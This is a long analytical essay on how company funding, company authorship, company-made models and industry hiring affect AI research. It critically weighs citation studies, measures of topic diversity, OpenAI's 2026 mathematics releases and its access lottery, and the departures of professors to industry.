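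In engineering, by contrast, company papers do about as well as academic ones, and Färber and Tampakis conclude that companies' research advantage may be specific to AI. The contrast is clear, but one other field is weak evidence for that conclusion. Joint papers score best in engineering too, by nearly as much as they do at the AI conferences, so their advantage may have little to do with AI. They may have more authors, or authors with two sets of colleagues who are likely to cite them.

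### A misleading measure of high impact

Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded papers, although these percentages are less informative than they look.

The percentages of "highly cited" papers come from the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. The 4,801 company-funded papers have an h-index of 570, so 570 of them, or 12 percent, have at least 570 citations. The 25,190 papers with other funding have an h-index of 893, which gives 4 percent, and the 19,820 unfunded papers have one of 380, which gives 2 percent. A paper therefore needs 570 citations to count as "highly cited" if it has company funding, 893 if it has other funding and 380 if it has none.

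Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. If ten of 100 papers have at least ten citations, and five of those ten have exactly 20, the h-index is ten, or 10 percent of the papers. Four identical sets combined have 400 papers, 20 of them with exactly 20 citations, so the h-index is 20, or 5 percent. The percentage halves although the papers are just as well cited. The company-funded group is about a fifth the size of the group with other funding, so some of the difference between 12 and 4 percent is due to group size.

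The medians in the same study are much better evidence. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, papers with other funding 44, and unfunded papers 10. The means were 304, 171 and 49. Company-funded papers do well across the range, and the gap in medians doesn't depend on a few highly cited papers. But funding type is a very weak predictor of an individual paper's citations. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and describe this as 13.3 percent of the variation, but that share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 percent.

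They also introduced a *citation preference ratio*, which compares the citations a group of papers receives with what its size would predict:

citation preference ratio = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

The citation ratio is a group's share of citations divided by its share of papers. If company-funded papers are 10 percent of all papers and receive 15 percent of the citations, their ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that researchers cite the group in proportion to its size. The ratio for company-funded papers has risen since 2019 and passed 1 in 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their low citation counts elsewhere in the study. The upward trend for company-funded papers is therefore probably more reliable than the level of their ratio.

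### Do company-funded researchers mostly cite each other?

The title of the paper by Gnewuch and colleagues describes company-funded research as more insular and more biased towards recent work. Both effects are small, and the insularity finding is weaker than the title implies.

One measure of insularity is the share of company-funded papers' references that go to other company-funded papers, minus the average share across all three funding groups. The difference was 2 percentage points, so authors with company funding slightly favoured company-funded work. Authors with public funding and authors with no funding favoured their own groups even more, which makes company-funded research the least insular of the three by this measure.

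Researchers without company funding are also citing company-funded work more. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references to such work grew by 44 percent in papers with public or non-profit funding, 41 percent in company-funded papers and 39 percent in unfunded ones. The similar growth across all three groups suggests that the whole field, and not only company-funded research, increasingly builds on company-funded work.

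Company-funded papers show only a small bias towards recent work. Their average reference was 4.79 years old, about seven weeks newer than the average of 4.92 years in papers with other funding. In unfunded papers, the average was just over five years. Even a tiny difference can be statistically reliable in a sample this large, and this one doesn't suggest that company money makes researchers neglect older work.

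### Subjects, trends and the dip after 2020

Färber and Tampakis also compared the papers' topics by matching some 310,000 topic labels against an expert vocabulary for the subfields of AI. Papers with a company author supplied about 7 percent of the matched labels overall, but more than twice that share in computer vision. Their share was also above average in language processing and machine learning, and close to average in AI ethics. They supplied few labels in knowledge representation and expert systems, and hardly any in theoretical foundations, distributed AI, or problem solving and search.

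Company researchers therefore concentrate on the areas that gained most from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data. This count can't show whether company researchers drew academics into those areas or moved there for the same reasons as everyone else.

In a preprint, Hagendorff and Meding counted how often company and academic papers used the words "adversarial" and "reinforcement", which belong to methods that became very popular. Company papers were about 11 percentage points more likely to contain them, and academic papers took roughly two years to reach the same level. Hagendorff and Meding conclude from this that industry sets trends ahead of academia.

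Two words are weak evidence for that conclusion. A company can use a term early without having invented the method, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues developed generative adversarial networks, one of the methods in question, at the University of Montreal. The words were also chosen with hindsight. Companies may have taken up other methods just as eagerly and then dropped them, and a search for successful terms would miss those. The finding is better evidence that companies adopt promising ideas quickly, wherever the ideas come from.

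The share of company-funded papers fell from 11 to 9 percent after 2020, which may mean that companies are losing interest in conferences. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies now publish more through preprints and their own websites, as OpenAI and Meta did with their reports on the language models GPT-4 and LLaMA. The pandemic and cost-cutting may also have contributed to the shift.

Growth in the field may also explain the smaller share. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. When a field grows this fast, companies can publish more papers and still have a smaller share. The number of company-funded papers would have risen even as their share fell from 11 to 9 percent if the total grew by more than about 22 percent over those two years.

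Authors have also been moving between conferences. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in language processing. Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the share of their papers in the main programmes of the field's own conferences fell by 19 percentage points. Most of this work went to a newer secondary track at the same conferences, but the share at general machine-learning conferences rose by almost nine points. Jurgens did not separate company researchers from academics, so this isn't evidence that companies are leaving. However, changes in where researchers publish can distort counts of company funding. If researchers with company grants sent more of their papers to NeurIPS, which is missing from the Scopus sample, company funding would seem to fall even if only the venue had changed.

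### Better work, better equipment, hired talent or publicity

Färber and Tampakis lean towards the view that high citation counts mean companies do better research. They reason that company papers are of higher quality as long as they are not much worse than academic papers in plausibility and originality. But they measured neither, so this condition assumes much of what they would need to show.

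Other evidence suggests that company teams have real achievements as well as fame. Liang and colleagues (2024), as summarized in a table in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), found that company teams' papers were more likely to be highly cited and to be "disruptive", which roughly means that later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Company teams also proposed more models that beat the previous best results.

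Hartmann and Henkel found no such advantage in *The Rise of Corporate Science in AI* (2020). According to Färber and Tampakis, Hartmann and Henkel studied 15,000 articles from five AI conferences between 2004 and 2016, and concluded that company and academic papers were of comparable quality on average and that the growing number of company papers had not lowered the standard. Both studies can be right, because most of Hartmann and Henkel's data come from before 2012. In the later study, company, joint and academic papers from 2012 had almost the same average number of citations. The gap opened the next year, and for papers from 2015 the averages were about 300 for company papers, 200 for joint papers and 21 for academic papers.

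This timing fits the idea that companies have better equipment. Deep learning took off after 2012 and gave an advantage to whoever had the most computing power and data. The citation gap appeared at about the same time and is largest for a few very rich firms. Companies also concentrate on the subfields where deep learning works best, and they have no citation lead in electrical engineering. Hartmann and Henkel particularly emphasize data, which large technology companies collect in the course of business and universities mostly can't obtain. But the evidence is circumstantial, because none of these studies measured how much computing power or private data went into each paper.

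Companies also put resources into tools for other researchers. PyTorch, a software library from Meta, is one of the most widely used in machine learning, and researchers who use it often cite the paper that introduced it. The citations are deserved, but they reflect how useful the software is more than how original the research was.

Hiring could produce the same gap even if better equipment made no difference. Companies recruit successful academics, whose next papers would probably have been cited often anywhere but now count as company papers. Hagendorff and Meding acknowledge that they could not separate this effect from the benefits of working at a company. According to Färber and Tampakis, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021) found that researchers with more citations were more likely to move to industry, and that their citations rose further after the move, at least at first. Selection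 therefore explains part of the gap, but the rise after the move suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

Selection is an even greater problem for the funding figures. Senior scientists with many publications are more likely to have industry partners in the first place, according to earlier research that Hagendorff and Meding cite.

The effect of publicity is easier to test, at least in part. Färber and Tampakis had online attention scores for about 13,600 of the papers they studied, based on mentions in news articles, blogs, policy documents and social media. Company papers averaged 28.6 and academic papers 12.0, but the median was 3 for both. A single company paper with a score above 3,000 raised the company average by ten points. The scores were also only weakly related to citations, so press coverage is unlikely to explain much of the citation gap. Researchers may still give a paper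 more attention because it comes from Google, which online mentions wouldn't necessarily show.

Where a paper appears probably affects its citations more than press coverage does. Jurgens matched language-processing papers at general machine-learning conferences with very similar papers at the field's own conferences, and found that those at the general conferences received about 75 percent more citations. When both papers came from the same author, the difference was about 118 percent. Jurgens doesn't claim that the venue caused this, and authors may well send their best work to the general conferences. Company authors are more common at leading AI conferences than in the field as a whole, so comparing company and academic papers across the whole field partly measures the difference between prominent and obscure venues. Within the five leading conferences, company papers' lead over academic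 ones on the percentile score falls by about half, from 0.43 to 0.23.

Subject matter could also inflate the gap, since vision and language papers were in fashion, but it may not explain all of it. Färber and Tampakis describe an analysis of about 90,000 preprints by Klinger and colleagues (2020), which found that papers with company authors had more citations even after allowing for topic, year and number of institutions.

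Better equipment and the hiring of successful researchers seem the most likely main causes, with prominent venues playing a smaller part. It is hard to say how much each contributes, because the companies with the most computing power also hired the best-known academics in the same years. Separating the two would require comparing papers by the same researchers with and without access to a company's machines.

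## Whether company involvement changes which questions are studied

Companies publish heavily on computer vision and language processing, and many of the academics they fund work on the same subjects. Researchers have found similar skews in AI safety and in studies of social media. Critics take such patterns as evidence that companies have changed the *research agenda*, the set of questions a researcher or field chooses to work on. But the patterns would look much the same if companies had only paid for work already under way.

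### Two histories with the same outcome

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 40 of whom study vision, and a company funds 20 people. It might pick 20 who already study vision, in which case nobody changes topic. Or it might pick ten who study vision and persuade ten others to switch to it.

| Researchers who study vision | Company picks 20 vision researchers | Company persuades ten others to switch |
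|---|---|---|
| Funded, before | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Funded, after | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Unfunded, before and after | 20 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Whole field, after | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Under both selection and persuasion, every funded researcher ends up studying vision and most of the others don't. The share of unfunded researchers who study vision is 25 percent under selection and 37.5 percent under persuasion. But someone who sees only the final numbers can't tell which happened without knowing that the field started with 40 vision researchers. If it had started with 30, persuasion would have produced the same result as selection did from 40, with all 20 funded researchers and 20 of the 80 unfunded ones studying vision.

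The usual remedy is to follow both groups over time and subtract the change among the unfunded from the change among the funded, which removes any trend that affects everybody. The result is zero for the first history and 50 percentage points for the second. This works only if the company has no effect on people it doesn't fund. If they build on its models or follow topics that its papers made fashionable, their research will change too, and the subtraction will remove some of the company's influence along with the trend. This is a serious problem in AI because almost everyone uses something that a company made.

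### Is the field getting narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at the whole field instead of at funded individuals. They sorted AI preprints into topics by analysing their text, and then used several measures of how widely the papers were spread. One of these, the Rao–Stirling index, also considers how different the topics are from one another:

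diversity = sum of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B), over all pairs of different topics

Suppose a field consists of vision, language and logic. Vision and language use similar methods, so the distance between them is 0.2, while logic is 0.8 from both. If each topic has a third of the papers, the Rao–Stirling index is 0.40 (each pair counts twice, once in each order). If vision and language grow to 45 percent each and logic shrinks to 10 percent, the index falls to about 0.23. A simpler measure, one minus the sum of the squared shares, is based only on how evenly the papers are spread. It falls much less, from 0.67 to 0.59. The Rao–Stirling index falls further because the topic that shrank was the one least like the others.

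The diversity of topics in AI research rose while deep learning was spreading into new areas, then levelled off and may have begun to fall. Klinger and colleagues found that companies studied a narrower range of topics than universities and worked more on language, vision and information retrieval. Papers with company involvement focused less on other AI methods, health applications and the social effects of AI. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also studied a comparatively narrow range of topics.

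A field can also narrow because researchers have found a method that works. Deep learning won contests in vision and then in language, and academics had good reason to take it up whether or not a company paid them. Company research would probably be narrower than university research even if companies had no influence on academics, because a search company doesn't have to teach the whole subject. The result for elite universities is more suggestive of influence, since it shows that academics with close industry ties resemble their industry partners. But a company that wants help with language processing will go to universities that are already strong in it, so the resemblance could also come from how companies choose their partners.

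### What the most cited papers value

Companies could also affect what researchers consider good work, even if the topics stay the same. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* by reading 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML line by line. Some of the papers were from 2008 and 2009, and the rest were from 2018 and 2019. They recorded how the authors justified each project, which qualities they praised in it, whether they mentioned possible harm, and who employed and funded them.

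"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" identified 59 values in 100 highly cited machine learning papers. The most common included performance, efficiency, novelty and generalization (working well on new data). Only 15 percent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and one discussed possible negative effects. The share with a company author rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19.

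The study is good evidence about what influential papers emphasise, but much weaker evidence that companies are the reason. Academics had their own motives for stressing performance. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* cites interviews from 2023 in which language researchers generally agreed that reviewers accepted only better benchmark scores without further justification. Silence about harm was also partly a convention, as NeurIPS did not ask authors to discuss the wider effects of their work until 2020. A stronger test would compare company and academic papers from the same conference and year, including rarely cited papers.

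### Who can afford to take part

Companies may raise the cost of competitive research and thereby influence researchers they have never funded. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to find out who gained and who lost when deep learning became popular.

Ahmed and Wahed started from 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. Few people had expected the method to do so well. To estimate who would have published at AI conferences without this win, they used conferences in other parts of computer science, such as software engineering, as a comparison. They weighted and combined these to match the pattern at AI conferences before 2012, then used the combination to predict what would have followed. This method is called a *synthetic control*, and the gap between the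 prediction and what happened is the estimated effect of deep learning's rise.

Large technology companies, as a group, published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted, a large increase given that they averaged only 23 a year per computer science conference. The world's top 50 universities published 40 more than predicted, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. These shortfalls are relative to the prediction, so a lower-ranked university could still have published more papers than before.

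The design gives much better evidence about cause and effect than a simple trend would, but it estimates the effect of deep learning, and companies' behaviour is part of the outcome. It also can't easily separate the cost of computing from commercial interest. Deep learning became profitable at about the same time as it became expensive, and companies might have come to AI conferences in large numbers even if the necessary chips had been cheap. Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in the papers and found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than either elite or other universities. This fits their explanation that access to computing power caused the divide, but it also fits the explanation that commercial interest did.

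Who publishes can affect which questions the field studies. Companies worked mainly with elite universities, and the universities that worked with them most actively had narrow research profiles by Klinger and colleagues' measure. If such universities publish a growing share of papers while smaller ones with broader interests publish less, the field narrows even if no researcher changes topic. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller institutions may be helping to preserve diversity. The field could narrow in this way without anyone taking company money, so counts of industry ties would miss the effect.

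Computing power can also favour some ideas over others. Hooker (2020), cited by Ahmed and Wahed, argues that a research idea may succeed because it suits the available hardware. Neural networks benefited from graphics chips that manufacturers had developed largely for video games, so these companies changed the direction of AI research long before they had any particular interest in it.

### Building on company-made models

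A laboratory that can't afford to train a large model can start with somebody else's. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, whose authors include Mohamed Abdalla, found that 87 of its 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large amount of text. The share was 86 percent both for academic papers and for those with a company author. Companies had produced nearly all of the models.

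The team also classified the earlier work that each paper depended on most, including its models, datasets and the previous best results it tried to beat. In every category, most of the work published in 2022 had a company author, compared with only 13.3 percent of the papers in the field's main archive that year. The team based its figure of at least three times the expected share on this comparison.

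That comparison overstates the difference. Abdalla and colleagues counted only 100 large technology companies to get 13.3 percent, while the new survey counted any for-profit employer. Bosten and Kleinberg used a similarly broad definition and found 36 percent for the same year. Among the 100 surveyed papers, the share was 44 percent. A majority is still more than either figure, but it cannot be three times as large as 36 percent, because that would exceed 100 percent.

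The widespread use of pre-trained models is the more important result, although researchers who rely on them still have a lot of freedom. A linguist can use Google's BERT to study legal contracts or Finnish grammar, and Google need not know. Studying how different training text would have changed the model is much harder, because it requires training the model again.

The survey weakly suggests that cost affects what academics work on. Eleven of the 50 academic papers analysed or tried to explain existing methods, which needs relatively little computing power, compared with five of the 44 company papers. Companies produced 16 new datasets to academics' ten, and five new pre-trained models to academics' two. These numbers are small, and academics may find analysis more interesting. Academics and companies also claimed record results in almost equal numbers, so academics had not stopped competing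 altogether. The team says its work does not prove that industry has captured the field, which would require evidence of intent or of what researchers would have done otherwise.

The surveyed papers predate ChatGPT, and researchers now depend on companies in a different way. Anyone could download BERT and keep it, and a copy from 2018 will still give the same answers today. Many of the strongest models now run only on their developers' machines. A company can replace such a model halfway through a study, or withdraw it before anybody has repeated the experiment. Researchers may therefore avoid questions that need a stable model, or stick with an older one they can control.

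### Evidence that academics keep their own agenda

If companies had taken over the research agenda, academic papers should have become hard to distinguish from company papers. Liang and colleagues tested something close to this in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), using 25 years of publications. Company teams were ahead on citations and record-setting models, but academic teams wrote most of the papers and were several times more likely to produce unconventional work. Both advantages remained after they controlled for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

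This is good evidence against the idea that academics now mostly follow companies. The papers from joint teams are less reassuring, since they looked more like company papers and lacked much of the novelty of purely academic ones. Working with a company may make academics more conventional, or companies may choose partners who already do conventional work.

Company money may also help professors do more. Gulbrandsen and Smeby (2005) surveyed professors in Norway and found that those with industry funding published more than their colleagues. According to *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, they also found that the money let professors take up more novel and interesting topics. These results make it hard to argue that company funding generally crowds out academic work. But productive professors attract funders, so a survey at one point in time can't show how much the money contributed. The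 professors with industry funding also described their research as more applied, which could be because companies chose professors who already did applied work or because the funding changed what they studied.

### Sudden changes in money and equipment

The most convincing evidence comes from events that changed researchers' funding or tools for reasons largely unrelated to the researchers. Most of this evidence is from fields other than AI.

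In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. The US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, sometimes invite proposals on a particular topic. Myers examined how scientists' responses varied with how close the topic was to their earlier work. Even a small change of direction required a lot of expected funding. If the same is true in AI, a company that wants more vision research will usually find it cheaper to fund somebody who already does it. Companies would then be more likely to select researchers who already study the topics they want than to persuade others to switch. Computer scientists may find it easier to switch than medical researchers, though, because they often need new software rather than a new laboratory.

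*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when researchers lose public funding. It links individual research grants at 22 American universities to publications, patents and careers, and identifies large, temporary cuts to federal funding in narrow fields. Researchers in an affected field can then be compared with colleagues in neighbouring fields that were not cut. This avoids much of the selection problem, because the cuts hit a whole field and didn't depend on any one person's interests.

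After the federal funding cuts, researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies, but they patented more. The lost publications tended to be better and more focused on basic research than average, while the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Private money replaced part of the lost funding, and companies more often owned the resulting inventions. The source of funding therefore seems to affect what researchers produce and who can use it.

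The findings cover many sciences and are weak evidence about AI in particular, where companies publish a lot of work openly and patents matter less than in drug development. The cuts also reduced researchers' total funding, so some of the lost papers may be due to having less money rather than to the shift towards private sources. A better test would keep total funding the same and change only its source. Still, the study suggests that public funding affects how much influence companies have, and that governments can increase this influence without intending to.

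*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) comes closest to AI. It studies how Microsoft accidentally changed researchers' direction with the Kinect, a motion sensor for video games released in 2010. Hackers soon found other uses for it, which gave computer scientists and engineers a cheap way to track movement. These researchers then produced more ideas and moved further from their earlier topics. The effect was stronger among those who had never worked on motion sensing.

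This is evidence that a company's product redirected research, but the researchers' work became more diverse, so industry influence does not always narrow the agenda. The result may not apply to today's AI, because a cheap tool that people can take apart is quite different from a large model on a company's servers.

### How OpenAI's proofs organise mathematicians' work

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to decide how to deal with hundreds of results from a model they couldn't use themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, announced new results on open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. If each group settles one problem, the model solved fewer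 than one in ten.

OpenAI had earlier approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over the company's decisions.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, and more than 600 replies informed its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group wants AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If companies release results anyway, AGMAI wants them to say how they chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve. It also says companies should pay for the work of understanding the results, but that existing non-profit organisations should decide who gets the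 money and mathematicians should direct the work.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published figures on the problems it had attempted, estimates of the computing power used, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It also pledged $5 million to a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to support mathematicians who evaluate AI results (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*, 2026). But it did not agree to stop the testing, which it considers important for developing tools for scientists.

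On 26 October OpenAI released results and also helped to organise the people who would study them. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented discoveries in mathematics, physics and computer science, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI described the manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still had to turn into scientific understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to do this. The experts also advised OpenAI on how to release each result.

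Under the terms Seskir (2026) describes in *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science*, the groups reach their own conclusions and get recognition for their explanations. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of the first organisers affects who takes part first and who gets early access. A day before the announcement, AGMAI had warned that letting companies choose the researchers who interpret AI results could limit mathematicians' control over their field and favour the companies' priorities. Seskir also worries that a company can now select the problems around which scientists organise their work.

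Nobody was studying these manuscripts before OpenAI produced them, so selection can't explain why the groups exist. It probably does explain who is in them, because anyone looking for people to study a result in complexity theory would ask complexity theorists.

OpenAI didn't invent the questions, however. Computer scientists had worked on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for more than 25 years, and its refutation would have attracted attention whoever found it. The company chose which problems to try and which results to release and when, and the model's abilities determined which problems it solved. Mathematicians who spend the next few years on these proofs will be working on what an AI could solve in 2026, which may not be what they consider most important. To measure how much research was redirected, somebody would have to find out what members of the groups stopped doing to make time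 for the proofs, and it is too early for that.

### A lottery for access to ChatGPT

OpenAI also offers academics in every field free access to its models. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published in November 2026, announces an expansion of the programme to as many as 200,000 researchers. The next round has 50,000 grants, awarded first come, first served, and each covers the recipient and up to two collaborators.

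Access of this kind could make researchers more dependent on one company, but it could also free them to pursue their own questions. Seskir describes how the mathematician Robert Lipshitz used a $20-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude to return to problems in knot theory that he had put aside. The models did much of the research, and he spent between 50 and 100 hours checking and rewriting the proofs. Other researchers may instead shift towards questions that the models handle well, and one example can't show which is more common.

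The first round of OpenAI's programme may offer a way to find out. It drew more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 people, for 10,000 places. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the company would fill these places by lottery among eligible applicants. Winners and losers should therefore have been alike on average at the start, so any later difference in their topics larger than chance would produce would come from the free access rather than from how people were selected.

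The comparison would miss part of the effect, because losing applicants could apply again in later rounds, and many could pay for a subscription or use another company's model in the meantime, making the two groups more alike. A few months is also a short time for a change of direction to appear in published papers, so preprints and grant proposals would be better sources. But the lottery removes the selection problem that weakens the CV counts and citation studies. Researchers would need the list of applicants, which only OpenAI can provide.

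## Professors hired by companies, and those who stay

Unlike free access to a model, a job offer from a company can take professors out of the university, along with their courses and their supervision of doctoral students. Audits of CVs largely miss this kind of industry influence because they cover only people still in a department, so a professor who left for Google a year earlier isn't counted.

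### Tracking 211 departures

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022), Gofman and Jin examined how these departures affect students by counting the AI companies that students later founded. The figures below come from the July 2022 manuscript, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024.

The researchers looked for AI professors on LinkedIn by keyword and by the names of 7,650 people who had reviewed for three large AI conferences or sat on their committees. They removed adjuncts and others outside the tenure system, then checked the remaining 4,086 profiles for professors who had moved to a company or taken an additional job at one. When they tested the method on four universities, it found about 71 percent of the AI professors there, so they probably missed some departures.

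Gofman and Jin found 211 departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. There was one in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, while 62 founded start-ups. The total includes 70 partial departures, in which the professor kept a university post.

The professors who left were increasingly prominent. At universities that lost someone, departing professors accounted for around 5 percent of citations to the university's AI professors between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19 percent in 2018.

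### From departures to students' start-ups

Gofman and Jin used Crunchbase, a database of companies, to find 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. For each university and graduation year, they calculated how heavily the university had been losing professors:

departure rate = average, over several years, of (AI professors who left that year ÷ all AI professors at the university)

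An average university had seven AI professors. If one leaves in a six-year period, the rate is 1/7 ÷ 6, or about 0.024.

They then tested whether a university produced fewer AI founders after its departure rate rose. Their model controls for permanent differences between universities, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley, for changes that affected every university in the same year, and for changes in each computer science department's rank.

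An increase of one standard deviation in the departure rate of tenured professors was associated with about 5 percent fewer AI founders. The manuscript puts that increase at 0.02, or slightly less than one extra departure in six years at an average university. The 5 percent is approximate because the manuscript ties it to different time windows in different places, and its summary table gives a standard deviation of 0.015, which would reduce the effect to about 4 percent.

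The absolute effect is small because the average university produced only 0.67 AI founders a year. The model uses the logarithm of one plus the number of founders, so the 5 percent drop applies to 1.67. That is about 0.08 fewer founders a year, or one fewer every 12 years.

The estimated effect on funding is larger. With a one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before a founder graduated, the founder's start-up raised about 20 percent less early funding, or $1.66 million less than the average of $8.32 million. Funding amounts were available for only 276 AI start-ups.

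### Ruling out other causes

A university in decline might lose professors and produce fewer founders. Gofman and Jin therefore ran the same tests on 1,531 graduates who had founded other information technology companies. AI departures had no detectable effect on the number of these founders or on their funding. This is their best evidence, because a general decline at the university or in the local economy should have affected both groups. The local economy is also an unlikely cause because 87 percent of the AI founders started their companies outside their university's city.

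To test whether the best students went elsewhere once well-known professors had left, Gofman and Jin counted new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships. They found no drop after departures. The test is rough because it covers only doctoral students, and some of the fellowships came from Google, Facebook, Nvidia and Qualcomm. If professors who moved to these companies helped students at their old universities win fellowships, the count could hold steady even if the quality of students fell.

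Two findings count against another possible explanation, that departing professors hired students who would otherwise have founded companies. If they had, departures during a student's degree should have mattered most, since those professors knew the student. But the number of founders fell mainly after departures four to six years before graduation, often before the student had arrived. Money raised by the professors' own start-ups, which could have paid for hiring students, also did not predict fewer student founders.

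Gofman and Jin conclude that students lost access to specialised knowledge. The effect came mainly from the departures of deep learning professors and of tenured professors at the ten highest-ranked departments, and it was concentrated among founders with a master's degree or PhD. Students who arrived after an expert left could not take the expert's advanced course or join the laboratory.

Gofman and Jin's explanation is reasonable, but they did not observe what anyone learned. Something specific to AI could still have drawn both professors and graduates into companies. They think a delay of four to six years makes that unlikely, but the delay also slightly weakens their own explanation, because it gives a university time to hire a replacement. And a student who joins a company instead of founding one may have had an excellent education. The study provides good evidence that departures can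 harm students, but little evidence of how much teaching suffers overall.

### Who moves, and for how much

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) report in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that young, highly cited researchers at leading universities are the most likely to move to industry. Citing this work, Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* that researchers about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio implies that at most one in 100 of the veterans could be expected to move in a year, since no probability can exceed 100 percent.

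Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 people who published mainly in AI, including some doctoral students and other non-professors. About 2.2 percent of those at universities moved to industry each year around 2010, and 3.4 percent by the early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, the rate rose from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. Most academics therefore stay in any given year, but losing a few percent each year adds up, especially if the most cited leave first.

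The same records show what people earned, adjusted to 2015 dollars:

| AI researchers | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent, industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Top 1 percent, universities | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |
| Average man, industry | $120,000 (2001–2010) | $158,000 (2011–2021) |
| Average man, universities | $99,000 (2001–2010) | $93,000 (2011–2021) |
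| Average woman, industry | $88,000 (2001–2010) | $113,000 (2011–2021) |
| Average woman, universities | $79,000 (2001–2010) | $77,000 (2011–2021) |

Among the highest earners, the pay gap between industry and universities grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. For the average man it grew from $21,000 to $65,000, which is still a lot of money but a much weaker reason to choose industry. The university averages may be low because the field's growth brought in more doctoral students and adjuncts. The industry figures leave out researchers' unexercised stock options, which could be worth a great deal at companies preparing to go public.

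The data end before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT. By 2025, some new PhDs were getting offers in the high six or even seven figures, according to *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025). Schneier and Sanders cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Such offers make news because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to what most people who leave a university will earn.

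Companies decide whom to hire partly by looking at conference papers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, tested this with submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects. They followed about 18,000 first-time authors and compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar review scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two.

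The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Acceptance made male students more likely to join one of the six companies and female students more likely to get a tenure-track post.

Hiring may therefore influence research before anyone changes jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that AI papers predicted jobs at the six companies better than they predicted university jobs, where papers in other areas of computer science counted for more. A student who hopes to work at Google has a reason to choose an AI topic, even if Google never pays for the research. But students who already want company jobs may also prefer AI, so this finding doesn't show whether job prospects changed their choice of topic.

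### Fewer papers after the move

Researchers publish much less once they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with people who moved from one university to another, which is fairer than comparing them with colleagues who never moved. Three years after moving, those in industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year than the comparison group. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points, or about a third, so many still published.

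They also produced 530 percent more patents, although from a low starting point. Their chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Akcigit and colleagues see a shift from open science towards research that companies own.

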